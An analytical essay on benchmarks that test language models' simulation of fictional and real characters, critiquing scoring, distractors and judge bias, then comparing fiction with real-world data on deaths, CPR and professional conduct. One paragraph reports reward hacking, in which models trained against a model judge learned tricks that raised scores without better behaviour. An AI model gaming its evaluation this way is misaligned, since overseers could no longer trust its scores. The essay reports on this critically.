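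The researchers must have used a different formula from the printed one, which can't give more than 0.18 because every chain has at least ten questions. They report a chain accuracy of 0.206 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on real people. Their numbers fit a count of every unbroken stretch of correct answers. A run of three correct answers contains six stretches (three of one answer, two of two and one of three), and a run of length *L* contains *L*(*L* + 1)/2. The table compares the two methods on invented chains of ten questions, where R is a right answer and W a wrong one.

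| Answers | Average accuracy | Formula as printed | Count of unbroken stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRRWRRWWRW | 0.60 | 6/55 = 0.11 | (6 + 3 + 1)/55 = 0.18 |
| RRRRRRWWWW | 0.60 | 6/55 = 0.11 | 21/55 = 0.38 |
| RRRRRRRRRR | 1.00 | 10/55 = 0.18 | 55/55 = 1.00 |

The paper's baselines support this reading. The researchers report a chain accuracy of 0.0400 for a model that guesses at random and 0.1138 for one that is right half the time. For a chain of fifteen questions, counting stretches gives about 0.04 and 0.12, while the printed formula gives 0.03 and 0.06. Anyone reusing the score should still check it against the team's code before comparing results.

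Average accuracy also needs an adjustment because random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. If a model can answer some share of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is that share plus a quarter of the remainder, so the share it can answer is (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. GPT-4o's 0.515 on fictional characters becomes 0.35. This estimate will still be too high if some of the questions leak their answers.

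The researchers tested ten models from 2023 and 2024. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average accuracy across all books, at 57.4% (43% after the correction), followed by GPT-4o at 55.9% (41%). GPT-3.5 got 30.2%, barely better than guessing. Scores were higher for real people than for fictional characters, for acts important enough to appear in a study guide's summary, and for older books.

These scores are out of date, but a near-perfect score from a newer model would be suspicious. In one of the Gatsby questions, he examines the broken string of a telephone book, and in another his eyes open and close. Even a reader who understood Gatsby well could not predict these acts. If many of the other chains contain similar questions, a model with a near-perfect score would probably be relying partly on leaks or on training on the books.

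### When the model has to live with its own answers

In the ordinary test, each question starts from what the person did in the book, even if the model had chosen differently. A real digital twin wouldn't have its mistakes corrected this way, so Li and colleagues also ran the chains with the model's own choices recorded in the history instead of the book's. Average accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.528 to 0.420, or from 0.37 to 0.23 after correcting for guessing. The researchers call this a snowball effect, in which early mistakes make later ones more likely.

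A digital twin could well go wrong in this way, but the experiment may exaggerate the effect. As the paper describes it, the researchers replaced the acts in the history but didn't change the situations, which each open by restating what the person did in the book. If a model chose the option in which Gatsby glares at Tom, the history for the next question would record the glare, but the situation right after it would describe Gatsby standing on the carpet, fascinated. Some of the drop may come from this contradiction. A fairer experiment would have a second model rewrite each situation to follow from the choice, although the story would soon diverge from the book, which would then no longer provide correct answers for scoring.

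Chain length doesn't seem to be the difficulty. In chains of twenty questions with an accurate history, the model got 40.2% of the first five right and 40.5% of the last five. Accuracy depended on recent information. Removing the earliest chapter summaries made little difference, but removing the latest ones lowered accuracy gradually, then more steeply once about ten were gone.

### Distractors matched in length

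ACTOR, the dataset that Gao and colleagues built for training and testing, has 17,560 test questions from 143 literary works. Differences in form often give away the right option, so the researchers tried to remove them. For each act by a character, a model first wrote three alternatives that suited the situation but not the character. It then rewrote them to match the real act in length, structure and formality, with speech in quotation marks wherever the real act was speech.

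Options that match in form can still contain clues to the correct answer. In one published question, somebody asks a chambermaid to keep a secret or reveal it, and her profile gives only her job. In the correct option, she promises, "Certainly not." In the other three, she speaks "greedily", "haughtily" or "eagerly". All four options are short, but only the wrong ones have an adverb, and each adverb makes her sound like a caricature.

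Another question asks how a young law student behaves when he is introduced to a baronet's daughter. The correct answer is that he behaves agreeably, and the alternatives are open disdain, slavish deference and pressing the lady's hand. Agreeable behaviour is the obvious choice, although the student's only recorded act so far is to receive the baronet's overtures "without warmth", which if anything suggests disdain. The scene is recognisably from Jane Austen's *Persuasion*. Austen writes that the daughter, Elizabeth Elliot, found him agreeable, so the extraction turned her opinion of him into a description of how he behaved.

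Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, scored 78.30% without training on ACTOR's data. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 76.96% before training on 270,856 pairs of real and invented acts, and 86.00% afterwards. It did almost as well (85.68%) on the 28 works kept out of training, so it hadn't simply memorised the plots.

The model may, however, have learned to recognise the distractors. The same method produced the invented acts in the training pairs and the wrong options in the test, including those for the 28 unseen works. A model that had learned only how a language model writes an out-of-character act would improve on both sets of books. Gao and colleagues show that real and invented acts had nearly the same average length in the training pairs, but they had built those pairs by choosing, from three invented alternatives, the one closest in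 length to the real act. Testing the model on the options alone, before and after training, would help settle this, but they don't report such a test.

They also tested their trained models without answer options, by having them act out scenes from novels and using GPT-5.6 Luna to grade the performances. All three models improved overall after training. But the 14-billion-parameter model, which was the best at choosing the right act, fell from 42.95 to 38.50 in faithfulness to the character. Its overall gain came from more human-like behaviour and better plots. The other two models improved in faithfulness, so the evidence is mixed.

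### Why the scores can't be compared

Two models that took both BehaviorChain and ACTOR scored much higher on ACTOR. Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.1% on BehaviorChain and 69.15% on ACTOR before any special training, and Qwen 2.5 14B scored 37.4% and 76.96%. Almost all of the difference must come from the tests, so the gap between BehaviorChain's top score in 2025, 57.4%, and ACTOR's 86.00% does not show that simulation improved by nearly thirty points.

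Distractors are one likely reason. The question about Agnes Rudd is hard because quietly covering the shortfall would also be in character. If the wrong options had her blackmail the chairman, burn the accounts or flee the country, nearly every model would answer correctly without being any better at simulating her.

The method also affects which weaknesses lower a model's score. A model that always picks the wisest course has an advantage on LifeChoice. The same habit could lower its score on BehaviorChain, where Li and colleagues found that models tended to choose the best behaviour over the one that suited the character, especially when the character had unpleasant traits.

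BehaviorChain and ACTOR also differ in their books, the actions they cover and the amount of history they include, so the distractors may not explain the whole gap. To measure the distractors' effect, a tester would have to keep the situations and correct answers and replace only the wrong options. Until someone does this, researchers can use the scores to rank models that answered the same questions, but not to measure progress from one test to another.

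### Answers without options

Leaving out the answer options removes the leaks in them and is closer to what a digital twin has to do, but it makes answers harder to grade. In BehaviorChain's open-ended version, the model writes what the person does next, and GPT-4o judges whether this suits the situation and the person's traits, without having to compare it with the book. BehaviorChain uses this method because several acts may be reasonable in the same situation. However, the book then no longer supplies the ground truth, and the score measures only whether GPT-4o finds an act believable.

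GPT-4o, the judge, was also one of the models tested, and it came first with 47.1%. GPT-3.5, from the same company, came third of ten, though it had finished eighth on the multiple-choice questions. Judge models may give higher scores to writing that resembles their own, which could explain these results, but they could also be a coincidence. The researchers acknowledge that using GPT-4o as the judge introduces bias.

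They compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on 200 answers. People agreed with 81% of its approvals and 87% of its rejections, but the errors don't affect all models' scores equally. If the same rates held for every model, people would approve about 45% of GPT-4o's answers, close to the judge's figure. They would approve about 23% of Qwen-Plus's answers, compared with the judge's 14.9%, because the judge rejected most of them and 13% of those rejections would be mistaken. GPT-4o's approval rate would then be about twice Qwen-Plus's, rather than three times as high, as it is by the judge's count.

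A model judge is even riskier when developers use it for training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *OdysSim* that models trained to score well with a model judge learned tricks that raised their marks without improving their behaviour, a problem known as reward hacking. The researchers could reduce it with programs that detect the tricks, but a tester should still use a different judge from the one that trained the model and have people read a sample of the answers.

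An alternative is answer matching, in which the judge receives the correct answer and decides only whether the model's answer means the same thing. This restores the book as ground truth and leaves less room for the judge's taste. But it is strict. If a model wrote that Agnes telephones the chairman and gives him until morning, the judge would have to decide whether a call counts as going to his house. If it wrote that she covers the loss herself, the judge would have to mark the answer wrong, even if it fit her character well.

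*AgentPersonaBench* (2026), by contrast, doesn't require one correct action. It gives a model an invented profile that implies a trait without naming it, puts the model in everyday situations, including some on websites and in desktop software, and passes any action consistent with the trait. The best models passed up to 84.7% of the time. Accepting any consistent action solves the problem of several actions being reasonable, but it tests whether a model can stick to a trait, which is much easier than predicting what one particular person did.

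In multiple-choice tests, too, several acts can be reasonable, which limits how high even a perfect judge of character can score. If two of the four options suited the person equally well in 30% of the questions, the best possible reader would get about half of those right and 85% overall. Li's team had people check the questions but not answer them, so nobody knows the highest achievable score on BehaviorChain.

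A tester can find out which options would be in character by giving readers the story up to the decision and asking them to mark every option that fits. If readers mark only the option the book chose, a wrong answer counts against the model. If they are divided between two, as they might be over whether Agnes confronts her friend or quietly pays, the tester can run the model many times and score how closely its split between the options matches the readers' split. That score would measure agreement with readers' expectations of Agnes, so the tester should report it separately from agreement with the book.

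## Checking whether invented characters act like real people

A question about Agnes Rudd can match her novel exactly and still have a "correct" answer that hardly any real bookkeeper would give. Finding out how often that happens requires comparing what characters do with what people do, which neither Xu's team nor Li's did. The most direct attempt dates from 2016, when Fast and colleagues built Augur, the system that mined everyday activities from 600,000 amateur stories. They worried that the stories might distort its picture of daily life, filling it with people "drawing swords and kissing in the rain", so they tested it.

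### How Fast and colleagues tested for bias

The stories, all set in the modern world, came from Wattpad, a website where amateurs publish mostly genre fiction. A program picked out verb phrases with a human subject, such as "he opens the fridge", and counted which objects the story mentioned within 50 words of each phrase. Augur links 54,075 activities to 13,843 objects and places.

For the test, the researchers drew 100 objects at random and took the ten activities that Augur linked most closely to each. They rescaled Augur's counts so that the ten added up to 100. They asked five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, to imagine a random person near the object 100 times and estimate how often that person would do each activity. They treated the average of the five estimates as the correct answer.

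Augur's figures differed from this average by 12.46 percentage points per activity, while an individual worker's differed by 6.47. For 84% of the activities, Augur's figure was within 4 points of the average. The researchers concluded that Augur was biased, but not far outside the range of individual workers.

That reading is generous, because the average difference can't be large when ten percentages have to add up to 100. Complete disagreement between Augur and the workers would have produced a difference of only 20 points. A difference of 12.46 means that about 62 of every 100 actions would have to move to another activity before the two lists matched. For an individual worker, the number is about 32. The workers also had an advantage, because each one's own estimate made up a fifth of the average it was compared with. If each worker had been compared with only the other four, the difference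 would have been 8.09 points.

The 84% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because for the overall average error to reach 12.46, Augur must have been wrong by at least 57 points, on average, about the other 16% of activities. A typical object has one or two such activities out of ten, probably the ones that Augur or the workers considered most common.

### Vague verbs and hissing cats

Most of the large errors came from vague verbs. Near a clock, Augur gave almost all the weight to "look", whereas the workers gave most of it to "check the time". Characters got into cars and went to stores, but the workers thought of people as driving cars and shopping at stores. These errors reveal little about how lifelike the stories are. A character who looks at a clock is usually checking the time, and a real person's diary might use the same words. Anyone who repeats the test should merge descriptions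 of the same act before counting them.

A smaller group of errors came from the drama in fiction. Of the things cats do, Augur gave nearly all the weight to hissing, while the workers spread theirs over the others. When the researchers entered a phone call followed by a curse, Augur's top prediction was that the person would throw the phone. The stories contained 3,783 instances of "throw phone" and 4,847 of "answer call". The stories must also describe answering a phone in other words, but real people throw their phones far less often than these counts suggest.

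Vague verbs caused most of the error, so the stories are closer to real life than the 12.46-point difference suggests. Nobody has calculated how much of the difference would remain without those verbs.

A more serious limit is that the test used people's guesses as its standard, and the researchers acknowledge that these may differ somewhat from the real world. Someone asked what people do near a piano will think of playing it, but a camera might mostly record them walking past or putting down a glass. The workers could also choose only from activities that Augur had found in stories, so the test could not detect activities that stories leave out.

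Fast and colleagues came closer to observing real behavior by giving a volunteer a wearable camera for two hours. On average, their program detected an activity in 96% of the camera images that showed it, and 71% of its detections were correct. It often mistakenly reported that the volunteer was sitting when the camera showed a tree, apparently because fictional characters spend more time sitting under trees than real people do. However, the volunteer was acting out a list of eight activities, such as walking, reading and buying something. The researchers also counted "pay" as correct whenever she approached a checkout, even if she bought nothing. The trial suggests that a program can learn from stories which activities go with which objects, but it can't show how often people do those activities.

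### Large acts and small ones

Fast and colleagues suggested that fiction may be less realistic in its plots and situations than in its characters' small acts. Characters stand trial for murder more often than real people do, but they behave in the courtroom much as anyone would. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They studied only small acts, and the exaggerations they found, such as the thrown phones, were in those acts. Testing the suggestion would require measuring large acts in the same way and comparing the errors.

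Book-based tests may take their questions from the parts of novels that are least like life. Xu's team asked only about important decisions, and Li and colleagues kept the most important act in each passage for BehaviorChain and discarded routine ones.

The length of the passages affects how many small acts a method finds. *LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026) presents a program that has a language model list what characters do and infer their traits. Rosenbusch ran it on *Pride and Prejudice* to collect behaviour that showed how agreeable the characters were and how strongly they supported the social hierarchy. The model listed 1,981 acts when the novel was split into 343 pieces of about two pages each, but only 578 when it was given whole chapters. Human checks on samples from the two lists found similar accuracy, so the model wasn't simply inventing the extra acts. BehaviorChain is stricter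 still, taking at most one act from each passage.

Li and colleagues compared more and less important acts. They called an act a key behaviour if a model judged that the study guide's chapter summaries implied it, and a sub-key behaviour otherwise. About three in ten were key, but the prompt required key behaviours to be "considerably fewer" than half, so this ratio isn't a finding about novels. Claude had already chosen the acts for their importance, so even the sub-key ones aren't small acts in Fast's sense.

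All ten models were more accurate on key behaviours than on other behaviours, for both fictional characters and real people. The researchers conclude that models concentrate on important behaviour and are weaker at the rest. The gap could also arise because a book usually prepares its readers for an important act, so the history given to the model contains more evidence for it. The act may also follow a familiar plot, or the model's training data may have described it. The same gap appears for real people, which is some evidence that familiar plots don't fully explain it, though biographers also choose which acts to emphasise.

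A tester who wants to learn about real people shouldn't let the key behaviours dominate the score. An easy way to prevent this is to report the two groups separately. It would also help to add small acts that a person's history makes predictable, such as whether Agnes telephones or writes, or whether she lets someone else pay for lunch.

Whether large acts are really the least lifelike depends on what is wrong with them. A murder trial is a rare situation, but a defendant in a novel might still respond to it as real defendants do. There are three separate things to check:

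- structure, such as how many people a character knows and how events are spaced in time
- responses, meaning what people do once they are in a given situation
- frequencies, meaning how often each situation arises

Researchers outside AI have measured all three, and fiction does better on some than on others.

### Who knows whom, and when they die

*Narrative structure of A Song of Ice and Fire* (Gessey-Jones, Connaughton and colleagues, 2020) examines George R. R. Martin's fantasy series, the source of the television show *Game of Thrones*. The researchers read its five books and recorded which characters met or clearly knew each other. Of 2,007 characters, 1,806 interacted with someone. The 14 main characters whose viewpoints Martin uses to tell the story had an average of 154 connections each. The researchers point out that this is close to 150, the number of stable relationships that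 the psychologist Robin Dunbar, a co-author, estimates people can maintain.

The match is less exact than it looks, because Dunbar's number refers to relationships at one time, while the average of 154 includes everyone a character met over five books, some of whom had died. Individual totals also vary widely, from 72 connections for Davos Seaworth to 214 for Jon Snow. The series was slightly unrealistic on another measure. In real social networks, people with many connections tend to know each other, but this tendency was absent by the fifth book.

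The researchers also studied the gaps between deaths, leaving out characters who appear in only one chapter. When they measured the gaps in chapters, the results fitted a pattern in which the time since the last death doesn't help predict the next one. When they measured the gaps in days on the story's calendar, the deaths came in clusters with long lulls between them. These gaps followed a power law with an exponent of about 2, so a gap twice as long was about a quarter as common. Other researchers have found similar patterns in the timing of real people's messages, trades and acts of violence. Martin may therefore have made a fairly natural sequence of deaths feel random by the order in which he tells it.

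The dates, however, come from a timeline compiled by fans, who had to guess many of them. The researchers dated each chapter by its earliest dated event, so if a chapter covers several weeks, all its deaths fall on the same day. This may have created some of the clusters. They also compared the gaps between deaths with the timing of other activities, not with death records, so their result doesn't show whether Martin kills too many characters.

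Other stories may not have such realistic networks. Labatut and Bost (2019) surveyed the research in *Extraction and Analysis of Fictional Character Networks* and found that many fictional networks lack the properties of real ones. They explain that a real network grows out of the choices of people pursuing their own aims, whereas a writer arranges the characters' meetings to suit a plot that has to be clear and appealing. *Topology Analysis of Social Networks Extracted from Literature*, by contrast, starts from the idea that readers won't enjoy a novel whose social network is too unlike those in real life.

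### Who joins a conversation

A book-based test is about what one person does next, so structure matters little to it. The closest thing to a measured comparison of responses is about conversation size. Everyday conversations seldom include more than four people. In *Something to talk about*, Krems, Dunbar and Neuberg suspected that this is because speakers have to keep track of what the others are thinking. If so, discussing the thoughts of an absent person should leave room for one fewer person in the conversation. For example, listeners have to think about Vera's mind when they hear "Vera wanted to study for that test", but not when they hear "Vera aced that test".

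They tested this on a university campus and in ten Shakespeare plays. On campus, research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis counted the people in 175 conversations and asked each group to repeat its latest exchange. For the plays, raters recounted the speaking characters whenever one entered or left. The table shows the average number of people.

| What they were talking about | Campus | Shakespeare |
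|---|---|---|
| An absent person's thoughts or wishes | 2.34 | 2.32 |
| An absent person, but not what they thought | 3.06 | 3.34 |
| Nobody absent | 3.43 | 3.51 |

Both on campus and in the plays, conversations about an absent person's thoughts were roughly one person smaller than the others. The averages are remarkably close, but some of that must be luck, because the researchers counted differently in the two settings. They included attentive listeners on campus but only speakers in the plays. They also classed a stretch of a play as being about an absent person's thoughts if the characters considered those thoughts at any point, but classed a campus conversation that way only if its latest exchange did.

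Films seem to resemble life in the same way. In *Clique size and network characteristics in hyperlink cinema*, Krems and Dunbar (2013) analysed 12 films about strangers whose lives intersect across the world and 10 more conventional films. They found few differences between the first 12 and either the conventional films or real life, and conversation size varied least. *Functional Benefits of (Modest) Alcohol Consumption* reports an average of 3.44 people per conversation across 65 real groups observed in pubs and bars. Because this figure comes from observation, it is a better yardstick than the guesses used for Augur.

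The resemblance may not hold for every playwright. In Technology and Society, Masías and colleagues cite a finding that the early plays of Chekhov and Shaw contain fewer exchanges between characters than Shakespeare's.

These studies do not show that characters also make realistic choices. Krems and colleagues attribute the limit on conversation size to the number of minds people can follow at once. Audiences have the same limit, so they would struggle to follow a conversation among seven characters. This keeps conversations in plays realistic in size, even when the playwright is a poor observer of people. Nothing similar stops an author from making thieves confess more often than real thieves do, since audiences can follow a confession as easily as a lie.

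### How often characters die

The strongest evidence against fiction concerns how often events happen, though it comes from soap operas. Crayford, Hooper and Evans (1997), in *Death rates of characters in soap operas on British television*, calculated standardised mortality ratios, in which 100 means that a group had as many deaths as national death rates would predict. The ratio for characters in *EastEnders* was 771, nearly eight times the expected number. According to The Independent, the ratio was 581 for Formula One drivers and 196 for bomb disposal experts.

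Even a violent soap opera like *EastEnders* had only 17 deaths in about 12 years, too few for a precise estimate, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 415 to 1,127. Still, the lower end of the interval is four times the normal rate.

Medindia's *Soap Opera Stars may be Accident Prone* describes a later study that produced a different total. The medical writer Rob Stepney examined 20 years of television and radio soap operas and found an overall death rate slightly below that of real life, but accidental and self-inflicted deaths were about seven times as common as in Britain as a whole. These programmes would have seemed realistic if only the totals had been compared.

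Soap operas can also mislead about how a situation turns out. In *Epidemiology and prognosis of coma in daytime television dramas*, Casarett, Fishman and colleagues followed 64 characters in nine American soap operas who had been unconscious for at least a day. Of these, 57 (89%) recovered fully, five died and two remained in a vegetative state. Real patients do far worse. The study shows that fiction can be unrealistic about the outcome of a situation as well as how often it occurs. It doesn't show that characters behave unrealistically, because waking from a coma isn't a decision. But a writer who wants a character back in the story has a reason to change the outcome, and could have a similar reason to change a character's choice.

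These figures don't apply directly to novels, because a soap opera needs new crises for decades, while a novel can make do with one. A tester could count the deaths, thefts or divorces in the books used in a test and compare them with official statistics, but calculating a rate requires knowing how much time the story covers. Martin's fans had to guess many of their dates, and plenty of novels are vaguer than his. Comparing causes of death, as Stepney did, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how much time passes.

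### Right responses, wrong rates

Suppose that bookkeepers in novels respond to every situation just as real ones do. The only difference is that novelists write about thefts more often, and honest mistakes less often, than they occur in life, because thefts make better stories. The table gives invented figures for what bookkeepers find when the accounts don't add up, and how often they report it formally instead of dealing with it in private.

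| What the bookkeeper finds | Share of cases in life | Share of cases in novels | Reported formally, in life and in novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake | 95% | 20% | 10% |
| A theft | 5% | 80% | 60% |

Real bookkeepers report 12.5% of the problems they find (0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 60%). Bookkeepers in novels report 50% (0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 60%). Someone who learned about bookkeepers from these novels would expect four times as many formal reports as real bookkeepers make, even though every individual response in the novels was realistic.

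How much this matters depends on what the simulation is for. Zhou's team gave their simulated customers specific airline or retail problems, so only the customers' responses had to be realistic. If a social scientist wants a model that generates an ordinary month in the lives of simulated employees, events must also happen about as often as they do in real life. A model that has learned those frequencies from novels will produce far too many office thefts.

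The mix of situations in a test can also change which model scores higher. For example, model A might predict the right response to 80% of thefts and 50% of mistakes, while model B predicts it for 60% of thefts and 90% of mistakes.

| | Score with the novels' mixture | Score with the real mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74.0% | 51.5% |
| Model B | 66.0% | 88.5% |

A test built from novels would rank A first, although B would be much more useful in a real office. To correct this, a tester can label each question by type of situation, score each type separately, and weight the scores by how often the situations occur in life. Survey researchers do something similar when they interview too few young people and give more weight to the ones they reached. The weights have to come from outside the novels, for example from a company's audit files. Such files may be easier to get than life histories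 because they only need to show how often something happened, not who the people were.

Weighting works only with enough questions of each type. If a thousand questions include six about honest mistakes, 95% of the corrected score depends on those six. Weighting can't correct for situations that novels leave out, so the tester has to write new questions about them and find the correct answers outside books.

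The labels can also hide differences between cases. Agnes's case would count as a theft, but the thief is her oldest friend and the meeting is the next day. Most bookkeepers who discover a theft face neither complication, so they might respond quite differently, and weighting would not reveal this. The tester needs records of what people did in cases like hers, which are most likely to exist for conduct at work. The tester would also need separate checks for whether the author's ideas about women, for instance, shaped what Agnes did.

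## Checking fictional professionals against real professional conduct

Hospitals, courts and police forces keep records of what their staff do, so a tester can check a fictional nurse or lawyer more easily than a fictional widow. There is also more reason to check professional scenes than scenes of ordinary life, such as quarrels, because most novelists have never resuscitated a patient or settled a lawsuit and must rely on research or other people's stories.

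Most of a working day is also dull to read about. *Cultivating the Trial Myth* (Conklin, 2026) cites a 2005 count in which television lawyers spent less than 1% of their time on legal research and less than 1% on drafting documents. Plots move faster when somebody breaks a rule, and an author can forget what stops real professionals from doing so. A nurse who finds a mistake, for example, has to fill in a form, could lose their licence and must face colleagues on the next shift. These are good reasons to expect fiction to depart further from reality when it depicts work than when it depicts private life, but researchers would have to measure both in the same way to confirm it.

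### Resuscitation on television

The most thoroughly checked professional act in fiction is cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and electric shocks given to someone whose heart has stopped. Diem, Lantos and Tulsky (1996), in *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation on Television*, watched 97 episodes of three American programmes and counted 60 attempts. In the programmes, 67% of the patients lived to leave hospital, while the highest rate in the medical literature was 30%.

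The 67% figure assumes that 18 patients on *ER* survived, although their outcomes were unknown because the programme seldom follows patients out of the emergency department. The programmes made it clear that 22 of the 60 patients (37%) survived to leave hospital, and 18 of those 22 were on *Rescue 911*, which re-enacts real rescues and chooses successful ones. In the two fictional dramas, *ER* and *Chicago Hope*, 4 of 42 patients certainly left hospital alive, or 22 of 42 if all the unknown cases survived. The survival rate for fiction is therefore between 10% and 52%, compared with 6.5% to 15% for arrests inside real hospitals. *Rescue 911* had the least realistic survival rate of the three programmes, at 100%, even though all its patients were real people.

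Others have since repeated the count. *Evaluating cardiopulmonary resuscitation in “The Pitt”* (Kulyk, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) compared a recent American drama known for its realism with earlier television studies and with registries of real patients. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Chinese TV dramas* (Zhou and Feng, 2026) examined 159 episodes of four series. The table combines their figures with those from 1996. Where it gives a range, the lower figure counts patients with unknown outcomes as dead and the higher figure counts them as survivors.

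| Patients | Attempts | Pulse restored | Left hospital alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ER*, *Chicago Hope*, *Rescue 911* | 60 | 77% | 37–67% |
| *ER*, in a 2014 study | 136 | 38% | 5% |
| *Star Trek* | 96 | 12% | not counted |
| *Grey's Anatomy*, *House* | 46 | 70% | 50% |
| Four Chinese dramas | 39 | 51% | 18–38% |
| *The Pitt* | 16 | 56% | 38–56% |
| Real patients in American hospitals | 235,560 | 71% | 22% |
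| Real patients outside hospital in Europe | 25,171 | 33% | 8% |

Excluding the real rescues on *Rescue 911*, no group of television patients in the table has a higher rate of restored pulses than American hospitals, and the crew of *Star Trek* restore a pulse far less often. Television differs more clearly in what happens afterwards, as it tends to leave out patients who survive the emergency but die a week later. About three in ten of the real hospital patients whose pulse returned went home, compared with at least six of nine on *The Pitt*.

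The wrong denominator can also exaggerate the gap between fictional and real survival rates. Zhou and Feng report a long-term survival rate of 35%, but this is 7 of the 20 patients who survived the arrest itself. Of all 39 patients, 18% are known to have gone home, which is within the 9.1% to 20.1% range that Zhou and Feng quote for Chinese hospitals. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Brazilian medical television shows* reports that 43.3% of patients survived in-hospital arrests on screen, compared with 17.4% in reality, but the screen figure appears to be for short-term survival.

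Television's patients are also younger than real ones. Bitter, Patel and Hinyard (2021), in *Depiction of Resuscitation on Medical Dramas*, found that elderly people made up 8.5% of the characters whose hearts stopped for medical reasons, but 51.1% of the people in an American registry. This difference in age explains some of the gap in survival rates. A tester would have to compare patients of the same age, with the same cause of arrest, before attributing the rest of the gap to the writers.

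Besides survival, the researchers recorded how staff performed CPR. On *The Pitt*, staff placed their hands correctly in 15 of 16 cases but pressed at the right speed in only three. In the Chinese dramas, they averaged 142 compressions a minute, while guidelines recommend 100 to 120. Actors can't safely press hard on a healthy colleague's chest, so some errors of technique come from filming and would not appear in a novel. Diem and colleagues also recorded whether anyone discussed CPR or mentioned an order not to resuscitate, which is closer to what a book-based test measures. Someone did so in only 8 of 37 deaths. A model that learned about doctors from these scenes would seldom predict such a conversation.

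### Rule-breaking

Ethical conduct is harder to quantify than patient survival. Czarny, Faden and Sugarman (2010), in *Bioethics and professionalism in popular television medical dramas*, analysed one season each of *Grey's Anatomy* and *House*. In both, they found many "egregious deviations" from professional norms and far fewer examples of exemplary conduct.

*Portrayals of Medical Research in Prime-Time Dramas* (Mulder, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) examines 170 episodes of medical and legal dramas, all with storylines about research. Of these episodes, 63.5% misrepresented research protocols or patients' consent. Ethics boards and other oversight bodies were central enough to be coded as a theme in 59 episodes, and 53 of those showed them mainly as an obstacle to the hero. The researchers also write that misconduct rarely has serious consequences on screen, but their data don't support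 so strong a claim. Of the 44 episodes that covered an institution's response to harm or misconduct, 20 ended in formal legal or regulatory action and 13 in no meaningful consequence.

Both teams, like those that timed chest compressions, measured the characters against professional standards. Real professionals also fall short of those standards. If real doctors often hurried through consent forms, a scene in which Dr House did so would be realistic, even if it was unethical. To find out whether dramas exaggerate, someone would have to count the same breaches on real wards and compare the rates.

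Medical students, who have a little inside knowledge, provide some evidence about how plausibly television portrays their profession. In *Australian medical students' perceptions of professionalism and ethics in medical television programs*, 69.2% of the students who had noticed medical mistakes on television thought the programmes presented them well, but only 42.0% thought so of professional misconduct. This is weak evidence because students have seen few cases of either, but it suggests that testers should judge a character's mistakes separately from deliberate breaches of the rules.

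### Lawyers, detectives and the mix of jobs

Fiction about lawyers is mostly about trials, but fewer than 2% of civil cases in American federal courts, and fewer than 1% in state courts, end in a trial. Most end in some private arrangement. Conklin set out to analyse every mediation or arbitration in popular American films, but had to give up the statistical part because he found only eight films that contained one. He doesn't say how many films he searched or how many contain trials, so we can't calculate a rate. Still, a model that predicts a lawyer will settle will usually be right about real lawyers but nearly always wrong about lawyers in films.

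Portrayals of lawyers on screen have changed more than real lawyers plausibly could have. In *Bad Lawyers in the Movies*, Asimow (2000) classified the lawyers in 284 films by whether he would want them as a friend and as his own lawyer. Among films with invented stories, 73% from the 1950s portrayed lawyers favourably, compared with 35% from the 1990s. Television series from the 1990s, however, mostly portrayed lawyers favourably. Asimow suggests that this difference comes from the format, because a series needs characters whom viewers want to see every week and a film does not.

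Asimow says his standard is personal. He thought well of the hero of the 1933 film *Counsellor at Law*, but 14 of 18 students he asked didn't want the character as a friend, and 13 of 17 didn't want him as a lawyer. His separate count of films based on true stories is more useful to a tester. By subtraction, nine of the ten from the 1990s were favourable. He explains that many of these stories were worth filming because a lawyer had done something brave. The selection was therefore misleading even though every case was real, as with *Rescue 911*.

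The evidence here on detectives comes from one observer. *The Appearance of Justice*, by the law professor Harris, quotes the journalist David Simon, who spent a year with homicide investigators in Baltimore. Simon reported that the police recovered fingerprints in 10% of cases and that laboratory work rarely settled a case, although jurors who watched television expected hairs and fibres. If the correct answer to a test question is that the detective sends a hair to the laboratory, that answer may be faithful to the story but unlike most investigations.

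Fiction also misrepresents how common different occupations are. In the 1980s, nearly a third of the characters on American prime-time television were enforcing the law or breaking it, a far higher share than in the population. A tester can check a collection of books for this problem by recording each character's occupation and comparing the totals with census figures. Reweighting the scores, as described for thefts and honest mistakes, will then correct the mix of jobs, but not any inaccuracies in how the characters do them.

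### From the screen to the novel

All these counts come from film and television, and some of the causes don't apply to novels. A novelist doesn't have to protect actors or bring the same surgeon back next week. A novel can also cover three months of paperwork in a sentence, or spend a chapter on a lawyer's doubts about settling.

The demands of plot do carry over from screen to page. In both forms, a verdict makes a better climax than a settlement, and a hero who defies a committee is useful to the plot. Asimow describes one story that exists in both. In Somerset Maugham's original story and the 1940 film *The Letter*, a lawyer and his client suppress evidence, and the lawyer goes unpunished. The client gets away with it in the story but comes to a bad end in the film, a change that Asimow thinks Hollywood's censors may have demanded.

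The television percentages therefore can't serve as estimates for novels, but a tester can use them to decide what to check, including outcomes, skipped procedure, and the choice between a public confrontation and a private arrangement. Someone building a test could code a hundred medical scenes from its books and compare them with hospital data, which would take days. Tests that favour important acts, such as LifeChoice and BehaviorChain, would probably omit paperwork even if a novelist included it.

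### What insiders can add

Some authors have worked in the profession they write about. Movie Mom's *The American Bar Association's Six Types of Movie Lawyers* (2016) mentions that a lawyer and judge wrote the novel behind the film *Anatomy of a Murder*. Such authors know things that official accounts leave out. A hospital's policy may require staff to report every error, but a former nurse can describe how the night shift decides which errors to report, and whom everyone protects. A memoirist can admit that she stayed silent out of fear, or because a friend had once done the same for her. Researchers who read only the policy would not think to ask about these practices or motives.

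Experience doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because insiders who write fiction are still trying to entertain. ABA Journal's *Hollywood Zingers* introduces several lawyers turned television writers, including a former public defender, and quotes one writer as saying, "I write what amuses me." All four Chinese dramas employed medical consultants, but their doctors still gave chest compressions too fast. Expert advice may have helped *The Pitt*, whose staff never shocked a patient with a flat heart trace, but its patients still survived to go home more often than real patients do.

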